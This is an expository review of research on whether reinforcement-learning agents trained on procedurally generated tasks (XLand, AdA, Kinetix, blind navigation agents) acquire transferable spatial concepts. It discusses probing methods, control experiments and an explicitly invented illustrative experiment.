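# Whether reinforcement-learning agents trained across varied environments acquire transferable concepts such as spatial awareness

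## What it would take to show that a concept has transferred

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated building or a robot's workspace, and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers long tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in, and the agents often failed after even slight changes to it. Agents trained across many environments tend to do better, and they often succeed in environments they have never encountered.

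It is hard to tell why an agent succeeds in a new environment. It may have learned something general, such as how to keep track of where it is in a room or what lies behind a door, or it may have picked up habits that happen to work there too. The difference matters when the task changes. If the agent must now find its way back to where it started, a running sense of its position will help it far more than a habit of searching along walls.

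### Agents, rewards and generated environments

At each step, the environment is in some state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern agents, this rule is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another.

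The aim, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalise it, is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the total reward it can expect from a given state onwards. Usually a reward counts for a little less with every step of delay, by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

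$V$ is the value function, and many algorithms train the network to estimate it alongside the policy. If the only reward is 1 for touching a key, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent walks straight there, a state 50 steps from the key has a value of about 0.61 and a state 100 steps away about 0.37. This matters when looking for spatial concepts because a value estimate is already a sort of distance measure, though only for distance to the reward.

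An agent with a camera observes only part of the environment's state. To act on what it saw earlier, it needs memory, often in the form of a recurrent network, which computes its internal activity at each step from the new observation and its activity at the previous step. Whatever lies behind the agent can affect its behaviour only through this carried-over activity.

Procedural generation means creating environments with a program that makes random choices, so the agent rarely sees the same one twice. Kirk and colleagues use Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI, as their running example. In Procgen, a single number, the seed, determines each level. Under the standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. A held-out environment is a level used only for testing, and a zero-shot test is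 one that allows no further training.

### What spatial awareness consists of

"Spatial awareness" includes several abilities, among them tracking one's own position and heading, judging the distance and direction of objects, knowing the layout of walls and other obstacles, and remembering what has gone out of view. An agent can easily have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it can accurately judge the distance to a visible door but have no record of the room it has just left.

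Navigation also draws on abilities that are not especially spatial. Parra Barrero (2023), in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, lists perceiving the environment, learning and using abstract representations, planning, and coordinating different modes of behaviour. An agent with a good map may therefore get lost because it plans poorly, and an agent may also reach its destination without needing a map.

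A further distinction concerns the frame of reference. Egocentric coding places things relative to the body: the key is three metres ahead and to the left. Turn around, and every such statement changes. Allocentric, or map-like, coding places things relative to the surroundings: the key is in the north-east corner, whichever way the agent faces. One can convert between the two, given position and heading. Suppose an agent starts at the origin and at each step moves a distance $d_t$ with heading $\theta_t$. Its position is then

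$$x = \sum_t d_t\cos\theta_t, \qquad y = \sum_t d_t\sin\theta_t$$

This running sum is path integration. An agent needs nothing else to get home across open floor, because the way back is $(-x,-y)$ rotated into the agent's own frame. The layout matters only if a wall stands between the agent and home.

The vocabulary of map-like coding comes largely from the study of mammalian brains. Place cells in the hippocampus fire at specific locations, and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at regular intervals that form a triangular lattice over the floor. As *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* recounts, recurrent networks that learn path integration develop grid-like activity, and networks that learn to reconstruct what they sense develop place-like activity. A formal definition exists too. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*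 treats a spatial cognitive map as a learned code for place that keeps a certain cost, averaged over time, as low as possible:

$$\text{cost at time } t = D(p_t, q_t) + P(q_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is a target code for the true location, $q_t$ is the code the network produces from its own estimate of position, $D$ penalises the mismatch between them, and $P$ imposes any further conditions the modeller sets on the learned code. This defines a good code for place, but it does not show whether anything downstream uses that code.

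### Four questions for a claimed concept

A representation is a pattern of activity in a network that stands for something about the input or the environment. A concept, in a sense strict enough to test, is a representation that encodes a feature of the environment, affects the agent's behaviour, persists when the environment's appearance changes, and can be used for tasks the agent never trained on.

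Others draw the line differently. Gomez, Quijano and Giraldo (2020), in *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a concept by behaviour alone, as a group of states that the agent treats alike within each task, even if the right action differs from task to task. They illustrate this with a rented car and two routes, one with a fuel station and one with a charging point. On a short trip the shorter route is best for every car, so the trip gives no reason to tell electric cars from the rest. A long trip does. The lesson carries over to rooms, since a task that never rewards going back gives an agent little reason to keep track of where it started. (Their agents do not arrive at concepts unaided. A dedicated training objective builds the grouping in.)

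The usual way to test whether a network encodes a quantity such as heading is to train a probe, a small model that is often just a linear regression, to predict it from the network's activity. If the probe predicts heading correctly in episodes it was not trained on, the activity contains that information. But better-than-chance accuracy is far too low a standard. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, a neuroscience paper that eLife published with its reviews, fed views from a virtual room into vision networks built to recognise objects. A linear readout recovered the viewer's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall, even when the networks had random weights. Views change smoothly as the viewer moves, and almost any large network will preserve some of that structure.

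An untrained-network control runs the same analysis on a network with random weights, to check how much of a probe's score depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, makes this a statistical test. The probe is trained on the real network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $k$ copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, so with 100 copies it cannot fall below about 0.01. In one demonstration, a probe was trained to predict latitude and longitude from a small language model's activity on place names. The word embeddings, before any further layer had processed them, already gave an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45. After randomised layers had processed them, it was still about 0.38. The trained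 layers scored higher than the randomised ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but an $R^2$ of 0.45 would not show that they had added anything, because the embeddings alone reached it.

Encoding comes easily, then, and does not show that the network uses what it encodes. One eLife reviewer argued that reading position off a large number of weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. The reviewer said the authors would need to have the network navigate, then disable the tuned units and see whether navigation suffers. The authors replied that they were offering a null hypothesis for others to beat, which seems fair, but anyone who claims more would still need to run the reviewer's test.

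The reviewer wanted a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes a network's activity or input in one respect and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Switching off part of a network can mislead. *The Dead Salmons* describes a toy system in which two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching A off doesn't change the output, because B still copies the input. Yet A can affect the output, since forcing it to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Large networks have many such duplicate routes, so unchanged behaviour after a deletion is weak evidence that a representation is unused.

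It is better to replace the encoded value with a specific false one and predict the mistake that should follow. If an agent's encoded heading is rotated by 90 degrees, the agent should set off at a right angle to the correct path, whereas damage alone would cause errors in no particular direction. The same source cites work in which causal methods, too, produced tidy explanations of random networks, so the experiment should also change the agent's activations by the same amount in a random direction, as a comparison.

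A transferred concept should also survive changes in appearance. A unit that seems to signal "near a wall" may respond only to one wall from one angle, as a reviewer suspected of the border-like units in the vision networks. Held-out environments with new colours, textures, lighting or camera positions can expose this, and benchmarks such as the Distracting Control Suite, described by Kirk and colleagues, vary object colours and camera angle. The same probe has to be used throughout, without retraining, because a probe retrained in each setting shows only that some code for position exists there, and that code could be different every time. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, a study of virtual agents, a recurrent network learned to track position in three environments, but in a fourth its performance stayed close to its level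 before training. The network may have kept the arithmetic of path integration and lacked only the fourth environment's place codes, which were newly assigned at random and which it had no way to guess.

The last step is to test the network on a new task, which can be done in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the new task and compares it with a fresh network trained on that task from scratch. Gomez and colleagues define transfer in this way, as an improvement over a baseline that uses information from the new task only. The second, stricter test freezes the trained network and trains only a new output layer, so success has to draw on what the network already computes.

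Failed transfer is harder to interpret than successful transfer. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) identifies two separate reasons why frozen image features can do badly on a new task. The features may be too specific to the old task, or splitting the network between frozen and new layers may separate neurons that had adapted to each other, a problem unrelated to what the features encode.

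### An invented example: from finding keys to going home

The following experiment and its figures are invented. An agent with a camera and a recurrent memory has trained to find a key in randomly generated rooms. The researchers then change the task so that the agent starts at an unmarked spot, wanders for a while, and earns a reward only for returning to where it started. They count the training steps each version of the network needs to succeed in 90 per cent of held-out rooms, and average the counts over several runs because reinforcement-learning results vary a good deal from run to run.

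| Network (invented figures) | What can change in training | Steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh network, random weights | Everything | 10 million |
| Key-finding network | Everything | 2 million |
| Key-finding network, weights shuffled within each layer | Everything | 7 million |
| Key-finding network, frozen, with a new output layer | Output layer only | 3 million |

The difference between ten million and two million shows weight transfer, meaning that a network trained on one task learns another faster than a fresh network does, whatever the reason. This would satisfy the definition in Gomez and colleagues. It is not enough to show concept transfer, which requires that the network does better because it reuses a concept it learned earlier.

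The head start may come from the scale of the trained weights rather than from a learned concept. Networks learn slowly from badly scaled weights, and any training may fix the scale. Shuffling the weights within each layer tests for this, because it keeps the same values but changes which connection has each one. The control is needed because results differ. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) sped up learning on medical images with random weights that matched only the mean and variance of pre-trained ones. In *Procedural Pretraining*, however, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling made accuracy drop dramatically in small language models.

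*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) provides a scale for measuring how much of the benefit survives shuffling, where 0 is a random start and 1 is the intact pre-trained weights. The shuffled network saves three million of a possible eight million steps, so it scores about 0.38. That share of the benefit needs no learned structure. If the shuffled network had needed only 2.2 million steps, almost none of the benefit would have depended on learned structure, and there would be no reason to explain it in terms of concepts.

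The other five million steps depend on how the weights are arranged, but that arrangement may not encode a sense of position. A network trained for a long time to find keys can pick out walls in an image and steer through doorways. Those skills would speed up learning on nearly any task in a room, including this one, even if the network kept no record of where the agent started. Fine-tuning cannot distinguish these skills from a sense of position, because the network can learn that sense during the new training.

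The argument therefore depends mainly on the frozen network. Nothing inside it changes, and the new output layer can only combine activity that is already present. If the agent still gets home, the network's activity already contained the direction home, or something that serves the same purpose, before the agent was rewarded for going there. A frozen random network is needed as a control here too, because a recurrent network with random weights retains a fading trace of its past inputs, which a new output layer might be able to use. Even if the control never reaches 90 per cent, the trained agent could be remembering what the furniture looked like at the start and searching for that view. Turning the lights off for the return journey would distinguish this from path integration, provided the network receives its own past movements as input, because only an agent that tracks its position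 from those movements could keep heading home in the dark.

If the frozen network succeeds, the researchers would still want to intervene on its activity. They would train a probe to find the activity that encodes the direction home, rotate the encoded direction by 90 degrees midway through a return, and watch where the agent goes. If it walks directly to the wrong spot, at the predicted angle, the evidence for concept transfer is about as strong as it can be. If the frozen network fails but fine-tuning is still quick, the result would show weight transfer with an unknown cause.

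### Why success in new environments cannot settle it

Much of the published evidence for general abilities in agents consists of zero-shot scores, and these are worth having. Suppose the key-finding agent, before anyone changes its task, finds the key in 95 per cent of its training rooms and 93 per cent of held-out ones. Kirk and colleagues call the difference between training and test performance the generalisation gap, and a gap of two points at that level of success means that the agent did not just memorise its training rooms. (The gap alone would prove nothing, as an agent that acts at random also has a gap of about zero.)

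When held-out rooms come from the same generator as the training rooms, they share its regularities. If the generator tends to put keys against walls, an agent that follows walls and grabs whatever is key-coloured will do well in every room without tracking its position, and will score about the same as an agent that uses a map. Adding training rooms does not help, because they share the regularity too. A test can distinguish the two agents by breaking the regularity, for example by putting the key in the middle of the floor. Kirk and colleagues argue on similar grounds against benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, because a new seed changes everything at once and experimenters cannot vary only the factor they care about. Their survey recommends combining procedural generation with factors that experimenters can control. Tests that break a training regularity have revealed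 goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one intended, as agents did in the game CoinRun.

A zero-shot failure can be just as misleading. If the key-finding agent is placed in a room without a key and rewarded for returning to its starting point, it will keep searching, because nothing it observes signals that the task has changed. Its activity may still contain an accurate estimate of the way back, but no output layer has been trained to act on it.

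## Agents trained from scratch on generated tasks in XLand and Kinetix

Agents in XLand, an environment that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2021, receive a statement of their goal along with their view of the world. The key-finding agent had no such statement. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generate both the goals and the layouts by program, so an agent can face an unfamiliar goal in an unfamiliar layout and still have the information it needs to work out what counts as success.

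### Worlds, games and co-players

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a simulated three-dimensional arena with walls on four sides. A program builds it by laying ready-made tiles on a grid. Some tiles are ramps to higher floors, and rules about which tiles can be next to each other keep the playable areas connected. The program then adds up to three players and some movable objects, which come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds and sends it back to its starting position. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9-by-9 grid allows more than $10^{16}$ distinct layouts.

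The game gives each player a goal made of predicates, simple statements that are true or false at any moment. A predicate might be that a player is holding a purple sphere, that a black cube is on the blue floor, or that one player does not see another. A goal lists one or more options, and each option is a set of predicates that must all be true together. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward at that step is

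$$r(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. The agent earns this reward at every step on which its goal holds, so it can earn more by reaching the goal early in the 900-step (two-minute) episode. Hide-and-seek, on which OpenAI researchers had earlier trained agents, needs only one predicate per player. The seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must not be seen. With about 200 predicates and three options of three predicates each, there are more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games.

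Co-players include one that stands still, one that acts at random, and capable agents from earlier rounds of training. An agent sees its own goal but not theirs. It also receives a camera image and a reading of the forces on whatever it is holding, and a recurrent network carries its memory from step to step. The agent does not receive its reward as an input, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

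### Choosing tasks and scoring progress

Most randomly generated tasks teach a given agent very little, because it either succeeds straight away or never earns any reward. An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses training tasks according to how the agent is currently doing. In XLand, the agent plays each candidate task ten times, a policy that picks random actions does the same, and the task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

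1. The agent does not already do well: $\Pr[R_\pi > m_1] < p_1$.
2. The agent reliably beats random play: $\Pr[R_\pi > R_{\text{rand}} + m_2] > p_2$.
3. Random play does not do well: $\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{rand}}] < m_3$.

Here $R_\pi$ and $R_{\text{rand}}$ are the total rewards of the agent and the random policy in an episode, and the other symbols are thresholds. If $m_2 = 2$ and $p_2 = 0.9$, for example, the agent must beat the random policy by more than two points in all ten episodes, which rules out tasks that are still too hard for it.

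Thresholds that help a beginner can hold back a better agent, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, a copy of the stronger agent with slightly altered thresholds replaced the weaker one. There were five generations, and each after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, the reward was modified so that an agent that reached its goal then had to undo it and reach it again, repeatedly. This taught the agents to go and change things rather than stand about. In a run resembling the third generation, removing the curriculum used to choose tasks cut the agents' score on harder games by about 65 per cent.

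Raw scores are hard to compare across games because 50 points may be excellent in one game and dismal in another. The researchers therefore divide an agent's score on each game by the best score that any mixture of already trained agents can secure against the strongest opposition available (the value of a Nash equilibrium). They then rank each agent's normalised scores from worst to best and compare agents at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well at every percentile in this range and higher at one or more. Because the comparison stops at the median, very high scores in a few games cannot make up for failure in many.

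DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary for general readers, reports that each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. These tasks drew on roughly 700,000 games but only 4,000 worlds, so the agents saw far more variety in games than in worlds. The final agent earned at least some reward in 95 per cent of 11,746 held-out test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. Some of these required the agent to make an opponent pick something up. The final agent's median normalised score was 112 per cent. Scores on the test tasks are measured against a fixed set of earlier agents, so a score above 100 means that the final agent beat them, not that it played close to perfectly.

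### What the agents could and could not do

Generated tasks are hard for people to interpret, so Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. These tasks include capture the flag, hide-and-seek, king of the hill, and physical puzzles such as keeping a ball from rolling down a slope. The final agent averaged 585 points on this set. The maximum was 900, which no player could quite reach because getting to the objects takes time.

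Some of these games were more familiar to the agents than their names suggest. The agents never trained on hide-and-seek, but they did train on games in which they had to see another player while that player was busy with something else. Hand-written games in XLand use the same predicates as the generated ones, so they test whether an agent can recombine what it has learned. Only some of the tasks also change the physical situation.

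Capture the flag is the task most relevant to spatial awareness, because the agent must take a cube from its opponent's base and carry it home. The best fourth-generation agent often failed to find its way back, whereas the fifth-generation agent usually succeeded. The improvement could come from a better sense of position or a better memory of the layout. But an agent could also get home by wandering until it saw the right floor, because each base is a floor of a particular colour and the goal names that colour.

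An experiment on changing goals gives better, though still weak, evidence against a reusable map. The researchers took 500 simple games with motionless co-players, lengthened the episodes by half, and replaced the agent's goal a third of the way through. In a comparison condition, they also wiped the agent's memory at the switch. Performance was almost the same either way, which they interpreted as robustness to a change of goal. It also means that a minute of moving around the world gave the agent little or no advantage on its second goal. An agent that had stored the layout, or the places where it had seen things, should have done better with its memory intact. The evidence is weak because the games may have been too easy to leave room for an advantage, or a benefit from memory may have cancelled out some cost of switching.

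In one case study, a purple pyramid stood on an upper floor that no ramp reached, a situation the world generator cannot produce. The agent circled the raised block and began throwing objects around. When a slab came to rest against the upper floor, the agent froze it in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or that it may just move objects around when nothing else works. DeepMind adds that such behaviours often look accidental but recur consistently.

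In the other case, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting them near each other, which means lining them up with the purple cube in the middle. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, looked at the result several times, and stopped once the arrangement was right. Shuffling is a general heuristic that would work in many kinds of tasks. Stopping at the right moment is more interesting, because the agent had no reward signal and had to recognise the correct arrangement by sight. That requires some representation of the cubes' relative positions and of the goal. However, this is one episode, and the researchers judged that the agent's value estimate still did not look like that of an agent that had finished.

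When a chasm separated the agent from its target, the agent fell in and stayed there, although it could have built a ramp across. Every drop in the training worlds had a way out. An agent with a habit of jumping down whenever the target lay beyond a drop would do the same, while one that represented which places it could get back from might have hesitated at the edge. The agent also failed when it needed several ramps in succession, and when it had to lure a co-player that was following it onto a particular floor.

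### The comparison with training from scratch

To test transfer, Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, on each of several of the hand-written tasks. They gave a fresh network the same amount of training on each task.

| Network | Average score, as a share of the 900-point ceiling |
|---|---|
| Fresh network after 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, no further training | 39% |
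| XLand agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

On most of the tasks, the fresh network never earned any reward. The fine-tuned agent learned, among other things, to lure the co-player onto the target floor. The experiment cannot show that agents trained from scratch "cannot learn these tasks at all", as DeepMind claims, because the fresh network had only a short, fixed amount of training and a basic set-up with no curriculum. The XLand agent started the task with about 2,000 times as much experience.

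This is strong evidence of weight transfer. But basic skills such as steering and picking things up could account for the whole gap, since a fresh network may never earn its first point without them. In the main text, the researchers report no runs with shuffled weights or with the network frozen, so the result cannot show how much of the advantage depends on particular things the network had learned to represent.

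### What the network encoded

Stooke and colleagues did look inside. They recorded the final agent's activity over 30,000 test episodes in three parts of the network: the recurrent memory, the module that processes the goal, and a goal-attention module that combines information from both and feeds the choice of action. To each set of recordings they fitted a Kohonen network, a sheet of reference points that spreads itself over the data so that neighbouring points cover similar activity. Each recorded moment belongs to its nearest point. If most of the moments at a point come from times when the agent is holding something, then one can guess "holding" for any moment that lands there. The researchers counted a property as encoded if such guesses reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8, where

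$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true cases guessed right}}{\text{all true cases}} + \frac{\text{false cases guessed right}}{\text{all false cases}}\right)$$

Blind guessing gives 0.5.

By this standard, the recurrent memory encoded whether it was early in the episode and whether the agent was holding an object. The goal module encoded how many options the goal had. The network also encoded whether the agent was in a rewarding state, which it had to infer from the image and the goal. It did not encode the truth of every predicate in the goal, so it seems to have tracked mainly the option the agent was pursuing. DeepMind concludes that the agents are "aware of the basics of their bodies and the passage of time".

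That wording is too strong. The network receives the forces on a held object, so whether the agent is holding something is almost one of its inputs. A recurrent network with random weights might well pass that test, and its activity might also change enough over an episode to identify the early stages. The main text reports no untrained-network control to check this.

The representation of the rewarding state is harder to dismiss, because a random network is unlikely to work out from pixels that a yellow sphere is near a purple pyramid. But the agent did not learn these relations from reward alone, since an additional loss trained the network to predict from its memory which of the goal's predicates were currently true. As with Gomez and colleagues' agents, a dedicated training objective helped build in the categories that the analysis then found.

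The best candidates for concepts in XLand are therefore relations such as "near", "on" and "holding". They apply to many objects, recur across thousands of layouts and lighting conditions, and serve goals that the agent never trained on. The architecture also passes the predicted predicates to the goal-attention module, so the predictions can influence behaviour. The main text reports no intervention on the network's activity. One test would be to overwrite the prediction in the three-cube puzzle so that it falsely indicates a correct arrangement, and see whether the agent stops shuffling too soon. The properties that Stooke and colleagues discuss do not include the agent's own position, its heading or the layout of the world.

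### AdA and adaptation within an episode

Unlike the earlier XLand agents, which needed new weights to get better at a particular task, DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), improves while it plays. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces AdA along with XLand 2.0, an extended version of the environment in which a system of production rules makes the dynamics vary as well. Suppose that a black cube and a yellow sphere turn into a purple pyramid when they touch, and that the agent's goal is to hold a purple pyramid. The agent can't discover this rule by looking, so it has to bring objects together and see what happens.

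AdA gets several trials at a task. The environment resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not, so its choice of action in trial $k$ can depend on everything it observed before:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta\left(a \mid h_1, \dots, h_{k-1}, h_{k,t}\right)$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_{k-1}$ are the histories of the earlier trials, $h_{k,t}$ is the current trial so far, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ over a vast number of tasks. Because a discovery in one trial can help in the next, training favours agents that find things out early and then use them. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because part of what the agent learns in training is how to learn. A curriculum again helps by sampling tasks, evaluating the agent on them, and keeping those above a fitness threshold. When DeepMind tests the agent, $\theta$ stays fixed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind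 AdA brings foundation models to reinforcement learning*, the agent learns within its context window, the stretch of past experience it can draw on, and takes a few minutes even for difficult tasks.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA adapts to held-out dynamics as quickly as people do, explores as if testing hypotheses, and can use a first-person demonstration. Adapting this way is different from having a concept beforehand. AdA's weights hold the procedure it uses to discover, for example, that the cube and the sphere make a pyramid, but it keeps that fact only in memory and loses it when the memory is cleared.

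A score averaged over trials can look the same for an agent that already has a concept that fits the task and one that is adapting, so it helps to score each trial separately. The first agent should do well from the first trial, while the second may start badly and then improve. Even a steep improvement is weak evidence of what the agent has stored. Suppose it finds a pyramid behind a wall in its first trial and heads straight for it in the third. If the reset put everything back in its old place, the agent could just be repeating the turns that worked. Starting it from a different corner would show whether it had stored the pyramid's location or only a route.

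Quick adaptation probably depends on some prior concepts. An agent that did not already separate objects from background, or predict that objects stay in place, would have far too many possibilities to try in a few minutes. AdA's speed is a reason to look for such concepts in its weights, but it does not show which ones are there. An agent with a very efficient search routine might need fewer of them than a person would.

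### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler world, without cameras or memory, which makes it practical to train on far more random tasks. It generates two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the thrusters and the motors in the joints, and must always make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. A scene can be a walking robot, a lunar lander, a pinball table or a catapult. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and −1 if the green shape touches a red one. A smaller reward at every step, $\kappa(d_t - d_{t+1})$, encourages it to reduce the distance $d$ between green and blue.

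The generator discards scenes that solve themselves if the agent does nothing, but it cannot tell which of the others are impossible. A curriculum method called SFL deals with those. It runs the agent on a large batch of random levels, estimates its success rate $p$ on each, and trains on the levels with the highest learnability:

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

A level scores 0 if the agent never or always solves it, 0.09 if the agent solves it one time in ten, and 0.25, the maximum, if the agent solves it half the time. In preliminary runs, two older curriculum methods, PLR and ACCEL, did no better than picking levels at random.

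Matthews and colleagues tested the agents on 74 hand-designed levels kept out of training, divided into small, medium and large. They trained a separate agent for each size, for five billion steps. The small-level agent quickly learned to solve most of its levels zero-shot, and the medium-level agent solved fewer. On the large levels, progress was slow and uneven, which the researchers attribute partly to a growing share of impossible levels among the random ones. As in XLand, a pre-trained agent fine-tuned on a hard level needed far fewer samples to learn it than an agent trained only on that level, and it solved some levels on which the latter made no progress.

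It is impressive that training on random arrangements of shapes prepares an agent for a designed machine. Matthews and colleagues credit the agent with "strong physical reasoning capabilities", but the contributions they list are the physics engine, the environment and two kinds of performance result, and include no analysis of the network's activity. The generator could also have produced the test levels, so they are unusual samples from the training distribution.

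Kinetix is a weak test of spatial awareness. The agent receives the position, rotation and velocity of every component as numbers, and nothing is ever out of view, so it doesn't need to work out where things are or remember them. Its goal also never changes. A network could carry over a useful physical concept of how motors and joints move things towards a target, or it could carry over a large set of reactions that tend to bring green closer to blue, encouraged by the distance reward. Testing it on levels where green must first move away from blue would help to show which it had learned.

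### Curricula since Kinetix

Choosing tasks has become a research field of its own under the name unsupervised environment design, which treats training as a game between a teacher that picks levels and a student that learns from them. If the teacher's aim is simply to make the student fail, it will pick impossible levels. A common remedy is to have it maximise regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the student's:

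$$\text{regret}(\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi'}(\ell) - V_\pi(\ell)$$

On an impossible level $\ell$, no agent can do better than the student, so regret is zero. But the best achievable return is usually unknown, so the teacher has to use an estimate.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extends the idea to competitive games with MAESTRO, a method that chooses the level and the opponent together. This is worthwhile because his regret estimates show that the hardest level on average and the hardest opponent on average need not make the hardest pair. The thesis also gives a reason for caution about broad competence. A search for high-regret football situations found a varied set, some involving the offside rule, in which TiZero, a strong pre-trained football agent, played badly.

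*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) applies environment design to pairs of a task and a level, so the curriculum varies what the agent must do as well as where it must do it. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) provides a large-scale benchmark for open-ended training with several agents. Training from scratch is no longer the only way to build a general game-playing agent. DeepMind's SIMA 2, for example, starts from a pre-trained Gemini model.

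Better curricula produce more capable agents, but the criteria above select tasks by difficulty, not by how the agent solves them. For the agent that finds the key by following walls, the success rate would approach 1, learnability would approach 0, and the curriculum would switch to other tasks before the agent had to keep track of where it is. Researchers have also tried using curricula to reduce goal misgeneralisation, but that too can work only if the generator sometimes produces a room where the agent's habit fails.

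## Navigation agents that build maps in memory

The analysis of XLand's agents left out position, heading and layout. A stored layout would have been hard to find in them anyway, because an agent with a camera can always look again and so has little need to remember the walls. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used agents without a camera, which sense only their own movement. If one of these agents steers round a wall it bumped into hundreds of steps earlier, some trace of that wall must have stayed in its memory.

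### Crossing a house without seeing it

Each episode starts at a random spot in a virtual replica of a real house. The agent receives the goal as coordinates relative to that spot, such as five metres north and two metres west. It can step forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Training took about two billion steps in 483 scenes, and the test used 1,008 episodes in 18 other scenes, with goals up to 30 metres away.

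The simulator does path integration for the blind agents. It adds up their movements without noise and gives the network its position and heading relative to the start at every step. The network still has to work out where it can walk. The reward helps with this during training, because at each step it equals the amount by which the agent shortened the walkable distance to the goal. The test gives no reward, and the network is an ordinary recurrent one whose design doesn't favour maps.

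The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of test episodes. Their routes were less impressive. The usual measure of efficiency, SPL, compares the length of the shortest path, $d_i$, with the length of the path that the agent took, $l_i$:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\, l_i)}$$

$S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that reaches the goal after walking 16 metres, when the shortest path is 10 metres, scores 0.625, which is close to the blind agents' average of 62.9 per cent. Another group's agent, which had a depth camera and a larger set of training houses, succeeded about as often as the blind agents (94 per cent) but had an SPL of 83 per cent.

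Wijmans and colleagues also ran a simple algorithm modelled on insects, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can head for the goal again. At each wall, they told the algorithm whether left or right was the better way round. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 46 per cent. The trained agents spend most of an episode near a wall too, but they evidently do more than follow walls.

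In a further experiment, the researchers trained agents in a single house each, with coordinates that stayed the same from one episode to the next. These agents learned nearly perfect shortest paths and never took up wall-following. In a new house, they succeeded 0 per cent of the time. So the same network, with the same training procedure, either memorised routes or learned a strategy that works in unfamiliar houses, depending on what it trained on. (The experiment changed two things at once, the number of houses and the coordinates, so it can't say how much each contributed.)

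### What the memory contains

To measure how far back the memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at every step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k=1$, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance improved until $k$ was about 1,000, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This figure is approximate because the network had not trained with a shortened memory. Agents that had done so performed better at a given $k$, but even with 256 steps, the most the researchers could feasibly use in training, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

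The agents have no sense of touch, but they can infer a collision when a step forward fails to move them as usual. A linear probe on the memory detected whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98 per cent accuracy, and a probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 values reached 96 per cent. The study compared these results with guessing, at 50 per cent, but not with an untrained network. Since the network receives its previous action and its position as inputs, some of that accuracy may not come from training.

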